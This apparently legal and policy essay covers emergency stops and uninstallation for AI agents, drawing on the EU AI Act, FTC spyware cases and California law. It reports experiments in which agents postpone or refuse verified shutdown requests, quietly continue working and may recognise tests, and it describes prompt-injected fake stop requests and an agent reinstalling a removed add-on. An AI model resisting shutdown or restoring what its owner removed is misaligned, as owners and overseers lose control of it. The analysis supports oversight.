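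If a model resists shutdown because its instructions conflict, the provider can specify in the agent's standing instructions which one takes priority. If the resistance comes from training, the model may need retraining. Whatever the cause, the resistance matters to users because they usually need an emergency stop while an agent is in the middle of a job, which is when the models resisted. The models always complied once the job was finished, but by then the user's mail may already be gone.

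### A larger test in 2026

A model that receives a "stop now" instruction may be unable to tell who sent it. An attacker can hide instructions in a file or web page that an agent reads (prompt injection), and an agent that obeys every such instruction is easy to sabotage. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a tool for checking whether a stop request carried the trusted operator's digital signature.

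Researchers took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a stop request and noted how the model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran the two sets of tasks without the check, and for Terminal-Bench 2 they planted false stop requests in the data the agents read. These are the Terminal-Bench 2 results:

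| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped by a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

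Without a check, most of the models that readily obeyed the operator were also easy for an attacker to stop. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but failed to stop for almost a quarter of the ordinary ones. With the check, it stopped every time on these tasks. A low rate of resistance is a poor target by itself because a provider could reach it by making the agent stop for anybody. The provider also has to give the agent, or the runtime around it, a reliable way to recognise its owner.

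Models didn't always comply even after confirming that a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had verified the signature. Kimi verified one request but still postponed, explaining that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When warned that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, it wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. These explanations fit Palisade's account of a drive to complete tasks, though Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason doesn't establish its motivation. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common stated reason for not complying was that the request looked suspicious, but few of the models that gave this reason checked the signature.

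On the two sets of programming tasks, most non-compliant responses contained the next command for the task instead of an open refusal. A provider that searches its logs for refusals would miss most of these failures.

The figures could overstate or understate how often models resist being stopped. Some failures may be mistakes in choosing an option, since in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures for which the researchers recorded a reason, the model agreed to stop but selected "postpone". But the test can't detect an agent that manipulates its operator so that the stop request never comes. All the tasks involved software. The goals came from the prompt, so the results don't cover goals a model might have acquired in training.

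The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other AI models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat, compared with 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to everyday behaviour, at least for programming agents. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply in 6.1% of tests, while Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 had no recorded failures.

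### What a legal duty can infer from these tests

The experiments are good evidence that asking a model to stop is an inadequate emergency stop. Several models from different companies have carried on after a clear request to stop, in some cases after verifying the request. Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, about one request in 330 fails, which is too many for an agent that can delete mail or make payments. A law can therefore reasonably require a stop that the runtime or operating system enforces, even before researchers agree on why models resist.

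The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often a particular installed agent will resist. Its provider may have added instructions about shutdown, and its memory and tools will differ from those in the tests. A provider could also easily meet a legal limit on the rate of resistance by choosing favourable wording for the test, since a change of wording cut Grok 4's rate from 72% to 2%. A regulator that wants such figures should require tests of the finished product with its normal instructions and several kinds of stop request, repeated whenever the provider changes the model.

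Intent is also a doubtful basis for a legal rule. Some proposals in the United States would impose legal duties when a system interferes with its shutdown, and they need to define interference by what the system does. If they defined it by intent, a provider could argue that its model had misunderstood its instructions, and the tests described here often couldn't disprove that.

A good result also doesn't show that a user can stop the whole agent. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' task commands and recorded only their responses, so an answer of "stop" in their test doesn't show that any process ended. Delegated or scheduled work may also continue after the agent stops, and *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent could trigger further activity. It recommends keeping records of everything an agent starts, stored where the agent can't alter them.

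A test of a product's stop function should therefore begin with an agent in the middle of a job, with a subagent running and another task scheduled. The tester would press stop, then use those records to check whether anything was still active or could start again. An agent like Yue's could fail this test even if its model passed every test of whether it accepts being shut down.

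## The EU AI Act: a stop function for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build in a working stop. This requirement doesn't apply until December 2027, and it probably wouldn't have covered Yue's mail agent.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that its definition of an AI system might not capture the actions agents take by themselves (reported in Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are sufficient, although it describes the Commission's views on agents as "only preliminary". The Commission seems to be right, because the definition covers systems whose outputs include decisions that can influence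 "physical or virtual environments", and an agent that deletes a file has influenced a virtual environment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that agents meet every part of the definition.

### What Article 14 requires

The stop function is part of the Act's rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

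The people who oversee the system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware that they may trust it too much. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

A "similar procedure" could be a command or a switch in an administrator's console. A chat message asking the model to stop probably would not qualify, given how often models in the shutdown experiments carried on. Providers have some room to argue, because overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". But oversight must also match the system's level of autonomy, so a weak stop is harder to defend for an agent than for a program that only gives advice.

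The power to reverse an output is easier to apply to advice than to actions. If a system recommends rejecting a loan, the overseer can approve it instead, but an agent may have sent the rejection before anyone saw it. Article 14 doesn't specify how long an output must stay reversible, or whether reversing it includes repairing its effects on other companies' systems. Since the Act counts decisions among a system's outputs, one could read it as requiring providers to make an agent's decisions reversible wherever the technology allows. It could also be read more narrowly, as requiring only that the overseer be able to replace the decision with a new one.

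These powers belong to the people the deployer puts in charge of oversight, so a job applicant rejected by an agent can't use the stop button.

### A safe state for an agent halfway through a task

The article doesn't define "safe state". The idea is fairly clear for a machine with moving parts. A lift that loses power, for example, should hold its position, and the passengers then need a way out. But an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave unfinished changes on several companies' computers.

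Suppose a recruitment agent has ranked 400 applicants, marked 350 of them as rejected in the employer's database and emailed 120 of those. A recruiter then notices that it has put everyone with an employment gap near the bottom, and she presses stop. If the runtime only freezes, the database still lists as rejected 230 people who have heard nothing, and a colleague may take those entries as final the next morning. If the agent finishes the job first, all 230 receive a rejection that may be wrong. Freezing is better, but a safe state would also require the runtime to cancel the queued emails, flag the 350 entries as unconfirmed and give the recruiter the names of the 120 people who may need a correction.

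For other tasks, freezing can do damage. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that restart and patch servers, which count as high-risk when they manage critical infrastructure. If such an agent has shut down the old server but hasn't started its replacement, an immediate halt leaves the service offline. The runtime then has to complete the switch or return to the old server before halting the agent.

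A broad reading of this exception could easily leave the rule with little effect. If a model delayed a stop to submit its finished work, as Kimi K3 did in the ShutdownMod experiment, its provider could defend the delay as an attempt to reach a safe state. The model therefore shouldn't judge which state is safe. The provider can decide in advance whether the runtime should complete, cancel or reverse each type of action after a stop, and set a time limit after which everything ends, even if unfinished.

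A workable definition for agents would require that the agent, its subagents and its scheduled tasks stay stopped until a person restarts them, and that the overseer can see which actions went through and which didn't. Article 14 doesn't mention subagents, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as a single system, so it would be odd if its stop button reached only one of them.

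European standards may eventually settle the question. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the standards were planned to be completed in the last quarter of the year. They argue from the law that it must deal with agents that take many steps without approval, but they don't describe the draft's wording. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

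### Logging, suspension and recall

The stop button is one of several linked duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs are for identifying risks and monitoring the system, which takes less information than a rollback. For example, an entry showing that the agent changed an applicant's status might satisfy the law, but nobody can use it to restore the record unless it includes the earlier status.

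Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale.

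To suspend a scheduled agent, the employer has to stop the runtime, disable the schedule and shut down the subagents, because telling staff not to use the agent doesn't suspend it. Meeting this duty therefore depends on the provider having built a stop that does all three.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawing a system means preventing any further supply. A recall applies to systems that customers already have, and can mean taking them out of service or disabling them without having them returned.

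If the agent runs on the employer's machines, the provider may need the employer's cooperation to disable it. But Article 20 gives the employer no right to demand removal, so an employer that no longer wants an agent can't use the article to have it removed if the agent complies with the Act. The article also doesn't list deleting memory or revoking tokens among the provider's measures, although a provider may need to do both to correct a fault. Separate EU rules cover uninstalling software and erasing personal data.

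### A recruitment agent and a mail agent

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess for safety, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes this list as exhaustive and explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by requiring a person to approve each decision.

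The recruitment agent is covered, because Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line:

| What the system does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter who makes the decision | Yes | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
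| Searches professional sites and produces a shortlist | Yes | It determines whom the recruiter considers |
| Files CVs in a database that recruiters can search | No | It organises information without assessing anyone |
| Arranges interview times | No | Its purpose is purely logistical |
| Helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy | No | The applicant controls it, outside the employer's process |

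If an agent does several of these things, the Commission would assess them together, so an employer couldn't escape the rules by having one agent rank applicants and another that works with it manage the interview calendar. The exemption also doesn't apply to any Annex III system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability or likely performance at work. An agent that scores applicants will usually do this.

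The mail agent on the home computer isn't covered, since sorting personal mail is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues place personal assistants that draft, prioritise and archive email under the Act's transparency rules and EU data protection law. The transparency rules require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which doesn't help an owner stop one. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, the Act doesn't affect private use of AI either, so the man at home has no duties as a deployer. The duty to build a stop button falls on the provider and depends on the agent's intended purpose, so the exemption for private use is not why his agent may lack one.

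A recruitment system that only produces a ranking is high-risk because the ranking can keep other people from getting a job, even though the system can't change anything outside its own database. The mail agent is not high-risk, although it can delete years of correspondence and write to anyone in its owner's name. The Act mainly covers harm to other people, and much less an owner's loss of control over his own property.

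Nannini and colleagues note that the draft cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems gives the example of an email agent that should have permission to read mail but not to send or delete it. That restriction would have protected Yue's inbox, but the standard supports a requirement that most personal mail agents don't have to meet.

Other EU law may give consumers control over the contracts that software makes for them. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a Commission proposal of 11 November 2026 on such software. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, some contracts or none, and they could change their choice at any time. This would help people who use agents to shop, but approving purchases does not replace the ability to stop the agent. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal before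 it becomes law.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that this law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

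Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standard on human oversight is still unfinished. Providers would then have to define a safe state themselves and defend their definition to a regulator.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 requiring the provider to add a stop function. How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers often replace the model inside an agent, which can greatly alter its behaviour even if the rest of the product stays the same. It would make sense to treat such a replacement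 as a significant change, at least when it affects how the agent responds to a stop.

### Whether intended purpose is the right test

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. The paper also argues that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

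The paper's opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person and, when told it was a computer program, tried to contact the company's security team. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were small, but the system's purpose would have given little indication of what it might do. Running a vending machine also isn't a purpose listed in Annex III.

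The problem is greater for general-purpose agents. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because customers could use them for almost anything.

The European Commission's draft guidelines contain the best answer to this criticism. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the whole system would be high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted high-risk uses. A company that sells an agent as able to do any office job would have to build in the stop function, even if most of its customers only wanted help with their calendars.

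Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer who changes an agent's purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system. This happens, for example, if a small firm takes an agent sold only for sorting mail and sets it to rank job applications. The firm must then provide the stop function itself, although it may have no access to the runtime where that function belongs. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that build general platforms either to exclude sensitive uses through contracts and technical limits, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee.

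This is a good reply to the claim that general-purpose agents escape the Act, but the guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind the courts even in their final form. Read literally, they could also make nearly every general assistant high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the category is limited. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November 2026 as a possible subject for its advice.

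The Commission's reading wouldn't solve the owner's problem even if the courts adopted it. A provider could rule out recruitment, credit and the other listed uses in all its materials, enforce the exclusion, and have no duty under Article 14 to make its agent stoppable, including one that can empty an inbox. Intended purpose is a reasonable test for rules about bias or training data quality, because the harm those rules address depends on the decision the system influences. The need for a stop depends more on whether the agent can delete, send or pay, and whether it works unattended.

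Lawmakers could require a stop function in more AI systems without extending the other requirements for high-risk systems. The main objection to a wider duty is cost, because high-risk status also brings risk management, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. Those requirements would be a heavy burden for the developers of a free mail agent, but even an open-source project such as OpenClaw already has a stop function.

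## Anti-spyware law and the Sony BMG case: when software resists removal

The EU's AI Act gives an agent's owner no general right to have the agent removed. In the United States, regulators and lawmakers dealt with software that resists removal in the mid-2000s, before people installed AI agents at home. They targeted passive programs, including copy-protection software that the record company Sony BMG had put on music CDs.

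### Copy protection that hid itself

Sony BMG's software limited buyers to three copies of a CD. To play the disc on a Windows computer, a buyer had to accept a licence agreement and let the software install. According to the *Complaint* (2007) brought by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Sony BMG used three such programs on more than 100 titles and sold about 17 million of the discs. One program, MediaMax 5.0, left files on the computer even if the user rejected the licence.

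Another, called XCP, hid itself. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006), it installed a driver that made Windows leave out any file whose name began with "$sys$", so XCP did not appear in the file browser or in the list of programs a user could remove. A virus with the same prefix in its file name was hidden too, even from security software. XCP's background service was named "Plug and Play Device Manager", which sounds like a part of Windows.

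A user who found the hidden XCP software and deleted it by hand risked disabling her CD drive. To remove it safely, she needed an uninstaller that wasn't on the disc. She had to submit her email address through a web form, wait for a reply and download the tool from a link.

The uninstaller then created a new security hole by leaving behind an ActiveX control, a small program that web pages can call. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who examined it, told SC Magazine that "Any webpage could install whatever software" through this control. The uninstaller for MediaMax 5.0 also created a vulnerability. In a 14 November 2005 post hosted by Microsoft (2005), Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, complained that the uninstall process was "still spyware-like" and that Sony BMG was making no effort to withdraw discs already on sale. In early December, the company released new uninstallers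 for both programs.

### What the FTC required of Sony BMG

The FTC settled with Sony BMG, which admitted no violation. The settlement's terms are in the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007), which prohibits the company from installing copy-protection software from its CDs without "a reasonable and effective means for consumers to uninstall the software". It also prohibits hiding files or giving them misleading names. Under its definition, uninstalling a program has four parts:

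- removing the program itself
- removing all files, Windows settings and components added during installation
- removing those that the program generated later
- "restoring all files, registry keys, and components" that the program altered

For an AI agent, the first three would cover the runtime, the add-ons and any memory stored on the computer. The last is a limited duty of rollback, which worked for copy-protection software because nobody wanted the changes that software made. But people often install an agent for the changes it makes. If a user asks an agent to rename 2,000 holiday photos and later uninstalls it, a literal reading would require the uninstaller to restore the old names. A law that borrowed this definition for agents should therefore require automatic reversal only of changes an agent made to establish itself, such as new startup entries or browser settings, and let the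 user choose whether to reverse the work she asked for.

As an exception, the order allowed Sony BMG's uninstaller to leave behind the record of how many copies a user had made, provided that the company had disclosed this on screen before installation and that the record didn't impair the user's computer. Without that record, a user could have reset the copy limit by uninstalling and reinstalling the software. An agent's provider might have similar reasons to keep a record of a used-up free trial. But the exception would be a poor model for access tokens, because a leftover token can do serious harm without affecting the computer's performance.

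The order also required Sony BMG to reimburse buyers of XCP discs for "up to $150 spent to repair" computer damage that was "a direct result of that consumer's efforts to uninstall XCP" before the current uninstaller came out. Buyers had 180 days to claim, and the company could ask for reasonable proof. In a letter about the settlement, the FTC (2007) said this relief went beyond what a private class action had already obtained. California negotiated a similar refund of up to $175, along with $622,000 in civil penalties, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*.

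This is a sensible way to divide the costs. A user who breaks something while removing software by hand would normally be responsible for the damage, but here the company had given her no safe way to remove it. The same reasoning could apply to someone who damages her mail settings trying to remove an agent that has no working uninstaller. However, the refund covered only repairs to the computer, and an agent's owner may face larger losses elsewhere.

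The FTC's legal argument matters for agents because it didn't depend on what Sony BMG intended. US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs it. The FTC alleged that the difficulty of finding and removing the software met this test. The case settled, so no court ruled on the argument. The order binds only Sony BMG, and only for its CDs. It expires on 28 June 2027 unless the government takes the company to court for violating it.

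### Zango and the reasonable way to uninstall

Zango distributed adware, software that displays pop-up advertisements. In a press release, the FTC accused it of providing uninstall tools that didn't work and of installing code that could secretly reinstall the adware when users tried to remove it. Zango agreed to pay $3 million. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) against Zango has more practical detail on removal than the Sony BMG order. Users had to be able to uninstall Zango's software through the Windows list of programs or another tool they could easily find on their computers. Zango could not require them to visit a website, download anything else, turn off security software or hand over personal information to complete the removal.

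The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the FTC's allegations gave too little detail for companies to predict what it would punish next. The FTC (2007) answered that it had listed the specific practices, and that the case supported the general principle that "a consumer's computer belongs to him or her, not the software distributor". The trade group had a point, because other companies must work out what the law requires of them from a settlement they were not part of. But the settlement's terms on removal are specific enough for an engineer to follow.

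Zango may not have followed the terms of its settlement with the FTC. In *Zango Practices Violating Zango's Recent Settlement with the FTC*, the spyware researcher Benjamin Edelman reported that his tests after the settlement showed violations. A duty to provide an uninstaller is of little use unless someone tests it by installing the software, removing it and checking what remains.

### California's anti-spyware statute

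California passed its Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act in September 2004, before the XCP discs went on sale. The text in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) has four clauses on preventing or removing an installation:

| Clause | What a company must not do | Further mental element | Security and maintenance exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22947.2(c) | Make software that the user has "properly removed or disabled" reinstall or reactivate itself without permission | "Intentionally deceptive means" | No |
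| 22947.2(d) | Claim that a user's action will uninstall or disable software when it won't | Intentional misrepresentation, with knowledge that the claim is false | No |
| 22947.3(c)(1) | Offer a choice to decline installation, then install anyway | Knowledge that installation will go ahead | Yes |
| 22947.3(c)(2) | Block attempts to disable software by falsely representing that it is already disabled | None listed | Yes |

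All four clauses also require the company to have acted knowingly, wilfully or while deliberately avoiding knowledge. A violation of the reinstallation clause is the hardest to prove because it requires deception as well. Deception under the act takes one of three forms: an intentionally false statement about something important, a description that omits or misstates important information in order to deceive, or a deliberate failure to give notice of an installation in order to deceive. A company that openly tells users its program will come back after removal has probably not broken the clause.

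The exception covers network and computer security, diagnostics, technical support, repair, authorised updates and remote management. Each exception applies only to its own section of the act, so this one doesn't protect a company that breaks the reinstallation clause, although a company that hasn't deceived anyone doesn't need it.

Two definitions narrow the act further. It protects only people who use a computer mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't protect an administrator removing an agent from an office computer. It also applies only to companies that are not "authorized users" of the computer. A licence agreement alone can't make a company an authorised user, but an agent's provider often obtains much broader permissions, such as controlling the mouse and opening files, and could argue that these make it one. The better reading is that the owner has allowed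 a program to work for her and withdraws that permission by removing it, but lawmakers in 2004 had no reason to settle the point.

The act also sets no penalties and doesn't specify who can sue. California would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition. The state used that law against Sony BMG, relying partly on the computer-crime section of its Penal Code.

Edelman argued in *California's Toothless Spyware Law* that the act prohibited conduct that was already illegal as fraud or computer abuse. Two privacy groups asked the governor to veto it because of late amendments from industry (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *Recommendation to Veto SB 1436, Spyware*, 2004). It still became a model for other states, where Edelman's *State Spyware Legislation* counted eighteen substantially similar bills. One bill also banned requiring users to complete a survey or download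 a separate program to remove software, which is close to what Sony BMG required.

*SB 1436* states that the California Legislature intended to revise the act to address "future innovations in computer technology and practices", which would seem to include AI agents.

### An agent that restores itself through an update service

Suppose a woman uninstalls an agent from her home computer and sees a message confirming its removal. The provider's separate update service, which checks for missing files every night, then downloads the agent's files again. By morning the agent is back with its old schedule.

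If the provider knew the update service would reinstall the agent, its message was a false claim that the software would be uninstalled, and California's act covers it. The provider probably broke the reinstallation clause as well. But if its engineers simply forgot to make the uninstaller remove the update service, neither clause applies, even though the woman is left with the same unwanted agent, because they didn't know it would return and deceived nobody.

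Self-repair also has legitimate uses. An update service can't determine from a missing file alone whether the owner, a virus or a failing disk removed it, and security software needs to recover from the last two. The service can distinguish the owner's removal from the others only if the uninstaller records that the owner chose to remove the program. Providers could reasonably be required to keep this record and check it before every repair.

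Google's Chrome browser shows how the problem arises with an AI model, though a model file alone is not an agent. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano, a model of about 4 GB, and uses it for writing help and, as 9to5Google (2026) notes, for detecting scams. *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how an Engadget reporter deleted the folder and found the file back several minutes later. Google replied that in February it began introducing a setting that turns off and removes the model, after which Chrome won't download it again.

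Under California's act, much would depend on whether deleting a folder counts as having "properly removed" the software. Google could argue that the setting is the proper method, at least for users who have it. That seems fair if the setting is easy to find. But a user who deletes a 4 GB file has shown fairly clearly that she doesn't want it, and Chrome could prompt her before downloading it again.

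In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff described similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Desktop. By his account, the program set up a connection to seven other browsers without asking, and restored it at every launch if the user had removed it. Sims's *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* reports that Hanff's complaint against Google rests on European privacy rules.

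### An agent that leaves a working token behind

Now suppose the uninstaller deletes every file on the woman's computer and nothing comes back, but the agent's token for her mail account still works. A subagent on the provider's server has a copy of the token and keeps reading her mail.

California's act covers software on a consumer's computer and defines software as instructions that a computer executes. A token is a credential, not a set of instructions, so intent hardly matters here, and a message that the program has been uninstalled would be true. The definition in the Sony BMG order also covers only the computer, so it would require the uninstaller to delete only the local copy of the token.

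The FTC could do more with its general powers. If the provider had promised that uninstalling would end all access to her mail, the promise would be deceptive. Without such a promise, the FTC could call the practice unfair. The provider would reply that she could have avoided the harm by revoking the token on the mail host's website, but that defence is weak if nobody told her the token existed. In the Sony BMG case, the FTC reasoned in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) that consumers couldn't prevent harm from software they didn't know about.

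The Zango terms suggest a better rule, under which uninstalling an agent would include cancelling its access, and the provider couldn't send users to another website to finish. The uninstaller itself would then have to ask the mail host to revoke the agent's token, which the OAuth revocation standard already allows where the host supports it. The uninstaller should make this request before deleting the local copy of the token, and tell the user if the request fails.

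### An agent that reinstalls a component nobody meant to restore

The hardest case is an agent that reinstalls something its user deleted, even though the uninstaller worked. A man has an agent that downloads his bank statements each month. He distrusts the agent's add-on that controls his web browser, so he deletes it. At the end of the month, the model can't open the bank's website, detects that the add-on is missing and runs a command to reinstall it. The provider never wrote an instruction to do this, and the model's output contains no false statement about it.

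California's reinstallation clause almost exactly covers the result, since software the user removed is back without his permission. But the clause applies to a person or company that acted knowingly and by deception. The model is neither a person nor a company, and its provider didn't know about this computer. If hundreds of users complained and the provider ignored them, a court might find that it deliberately avoided knowing. That would satisfy the knowledge requirement, but the state would still have to prove deception.

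Trying to prove that the model itself intended to defeat the removal wouldn't help much, because the models' motives remained in dispute even after the shutdown experiments.

The FTC's unfairness test fits this case better because it is based on injury. The FTC can also add up small harms across many consumers, as it did with Sony BMG. But the FTC chooses its cases, usually after the harm has occurred, and the man can't make it act. It would also have to show substantial injury, which is difficult if the add-on came back and did nothing except fetch his bank statements.

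A rule could avoid the question of intent by requiring a safeguard. The runtime would keep a list of software the owner has removed and ask the owner before reinstalling any of it. Because the model could download the add-on under another name or write a short program that does the same work, the runtime should also ask before installing any new software and limit which programs the agent can run. These questions would interrupt some jobs, which is a drawback for an agent meant to work unattended. Providers can't predict everything the model will do, but they can build and test this safeguard in advance, so it would be fair to hold them responsible if it is missing.

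### AI lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

No regulator or private plaintiff appears to have used California's anti-spyware act, or the FTC's terms on uninstallation, against an AI product in 2025 or 2026. People who object to unwanted AI features have mostly relied on privacy law. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google*, filed in November 2025, accuse Google of secretly turning on its Gemini assistant for users of Gmail, Chat and Meet. *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After 'Secretly' Turning On Gemini AI* lists claims under wiretapping, stored communications and computer access laws. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed what appears to be the same suit because the plaintiffs hadn't specified what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced. The judge gave them permission to amend it.

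The law firm survey *The Wave Continues To Build* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes two more suits from July 2026 over the interception of conversations, one against the maker of an AI notetaker and the other against the maker of an AI telephone ordering system. Such claims can make an agent's provider liable for reading somebody's messages, but they would be hard to apply to an agent that reinstalls itself and reads nothing new.

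*Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that parents have asked a federal court to order Google to remove Gemini from its classroom products. If they win, the court will have to decide what Google must remove, which could include data and access that remain after the assistant disappears from the screen.

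## EU rules on uninstalling built-in software, applied to AI assistants

The company that makes a phone or computer's built-in AI assistant often also controls the operating system, so it decides whether the owner can delete the assistant. The EU regulates this through a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. A separate security law covers erasing the data a product has stored.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

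The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission designates them mainly by size, and one threshold is a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* lists the designated operating systems as Google's Android, Apple's iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft's Windows. macOS is not among them, so the act wouldn't have covered the Mac mini on which Yue ran OpenClaw.

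Under Article 6(3), a gatekeeper must let users "easily un-install any software applications" on its operating system. It can refuse only if the application is essential to the operating system or the device and third parties can't technically offer it as a separate product. A phone's settings program probably meets both conditions. A web browser doesn't meet the second, even if parts of the system rely on it, because other companies make browsers.

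Prighter's *Recital 49* reproduces the part of the act's preamble that explains this duty, and it mentions only the first condition. A preamble can help to interpret an article but can't remove a condition from it, so a gatekeeper would have a weak argument if it claimed from this omission that being essential is enough.

The duty covers applications from any company, so Microsoft can't prevent a Windows user from deleting another developer's agent. But the duty falls on Microsoft alone, and the agent's developer doesn't have to supply an uninstaller that works well. The act doesn't define uninstalling, which has led to a dispute over Android.

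### Why a competition rule differs from a safety rule

According to the recital, the duty exists because a gatekeeper can favour its own services by pre-installing them, and users have more choice if they can remove them. A safety rule would instead aim to make sure that software the owner no longer wants can no longer do anything.

The two aims lead to different judgments about what remains after removal. An unused assistant that takes up half a gigabyte of storage hurts competition by leaving less room for rival products, but it poses no risk to the owner's mail if it can't start. A working access token on a remote server takes up no space on the phone and has little effect on competition, but it may let a subagent keep reading that mail. Article 6(3) covers applications on an operating system, so it does little about the token.

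A company's size is also a poor guide to how much harm its agent can do. A start-up whose agent has 40,000 users is far too small to be a gatekeeper, but that agent may be able to delete every file on a computer.

### Erasing data and settings

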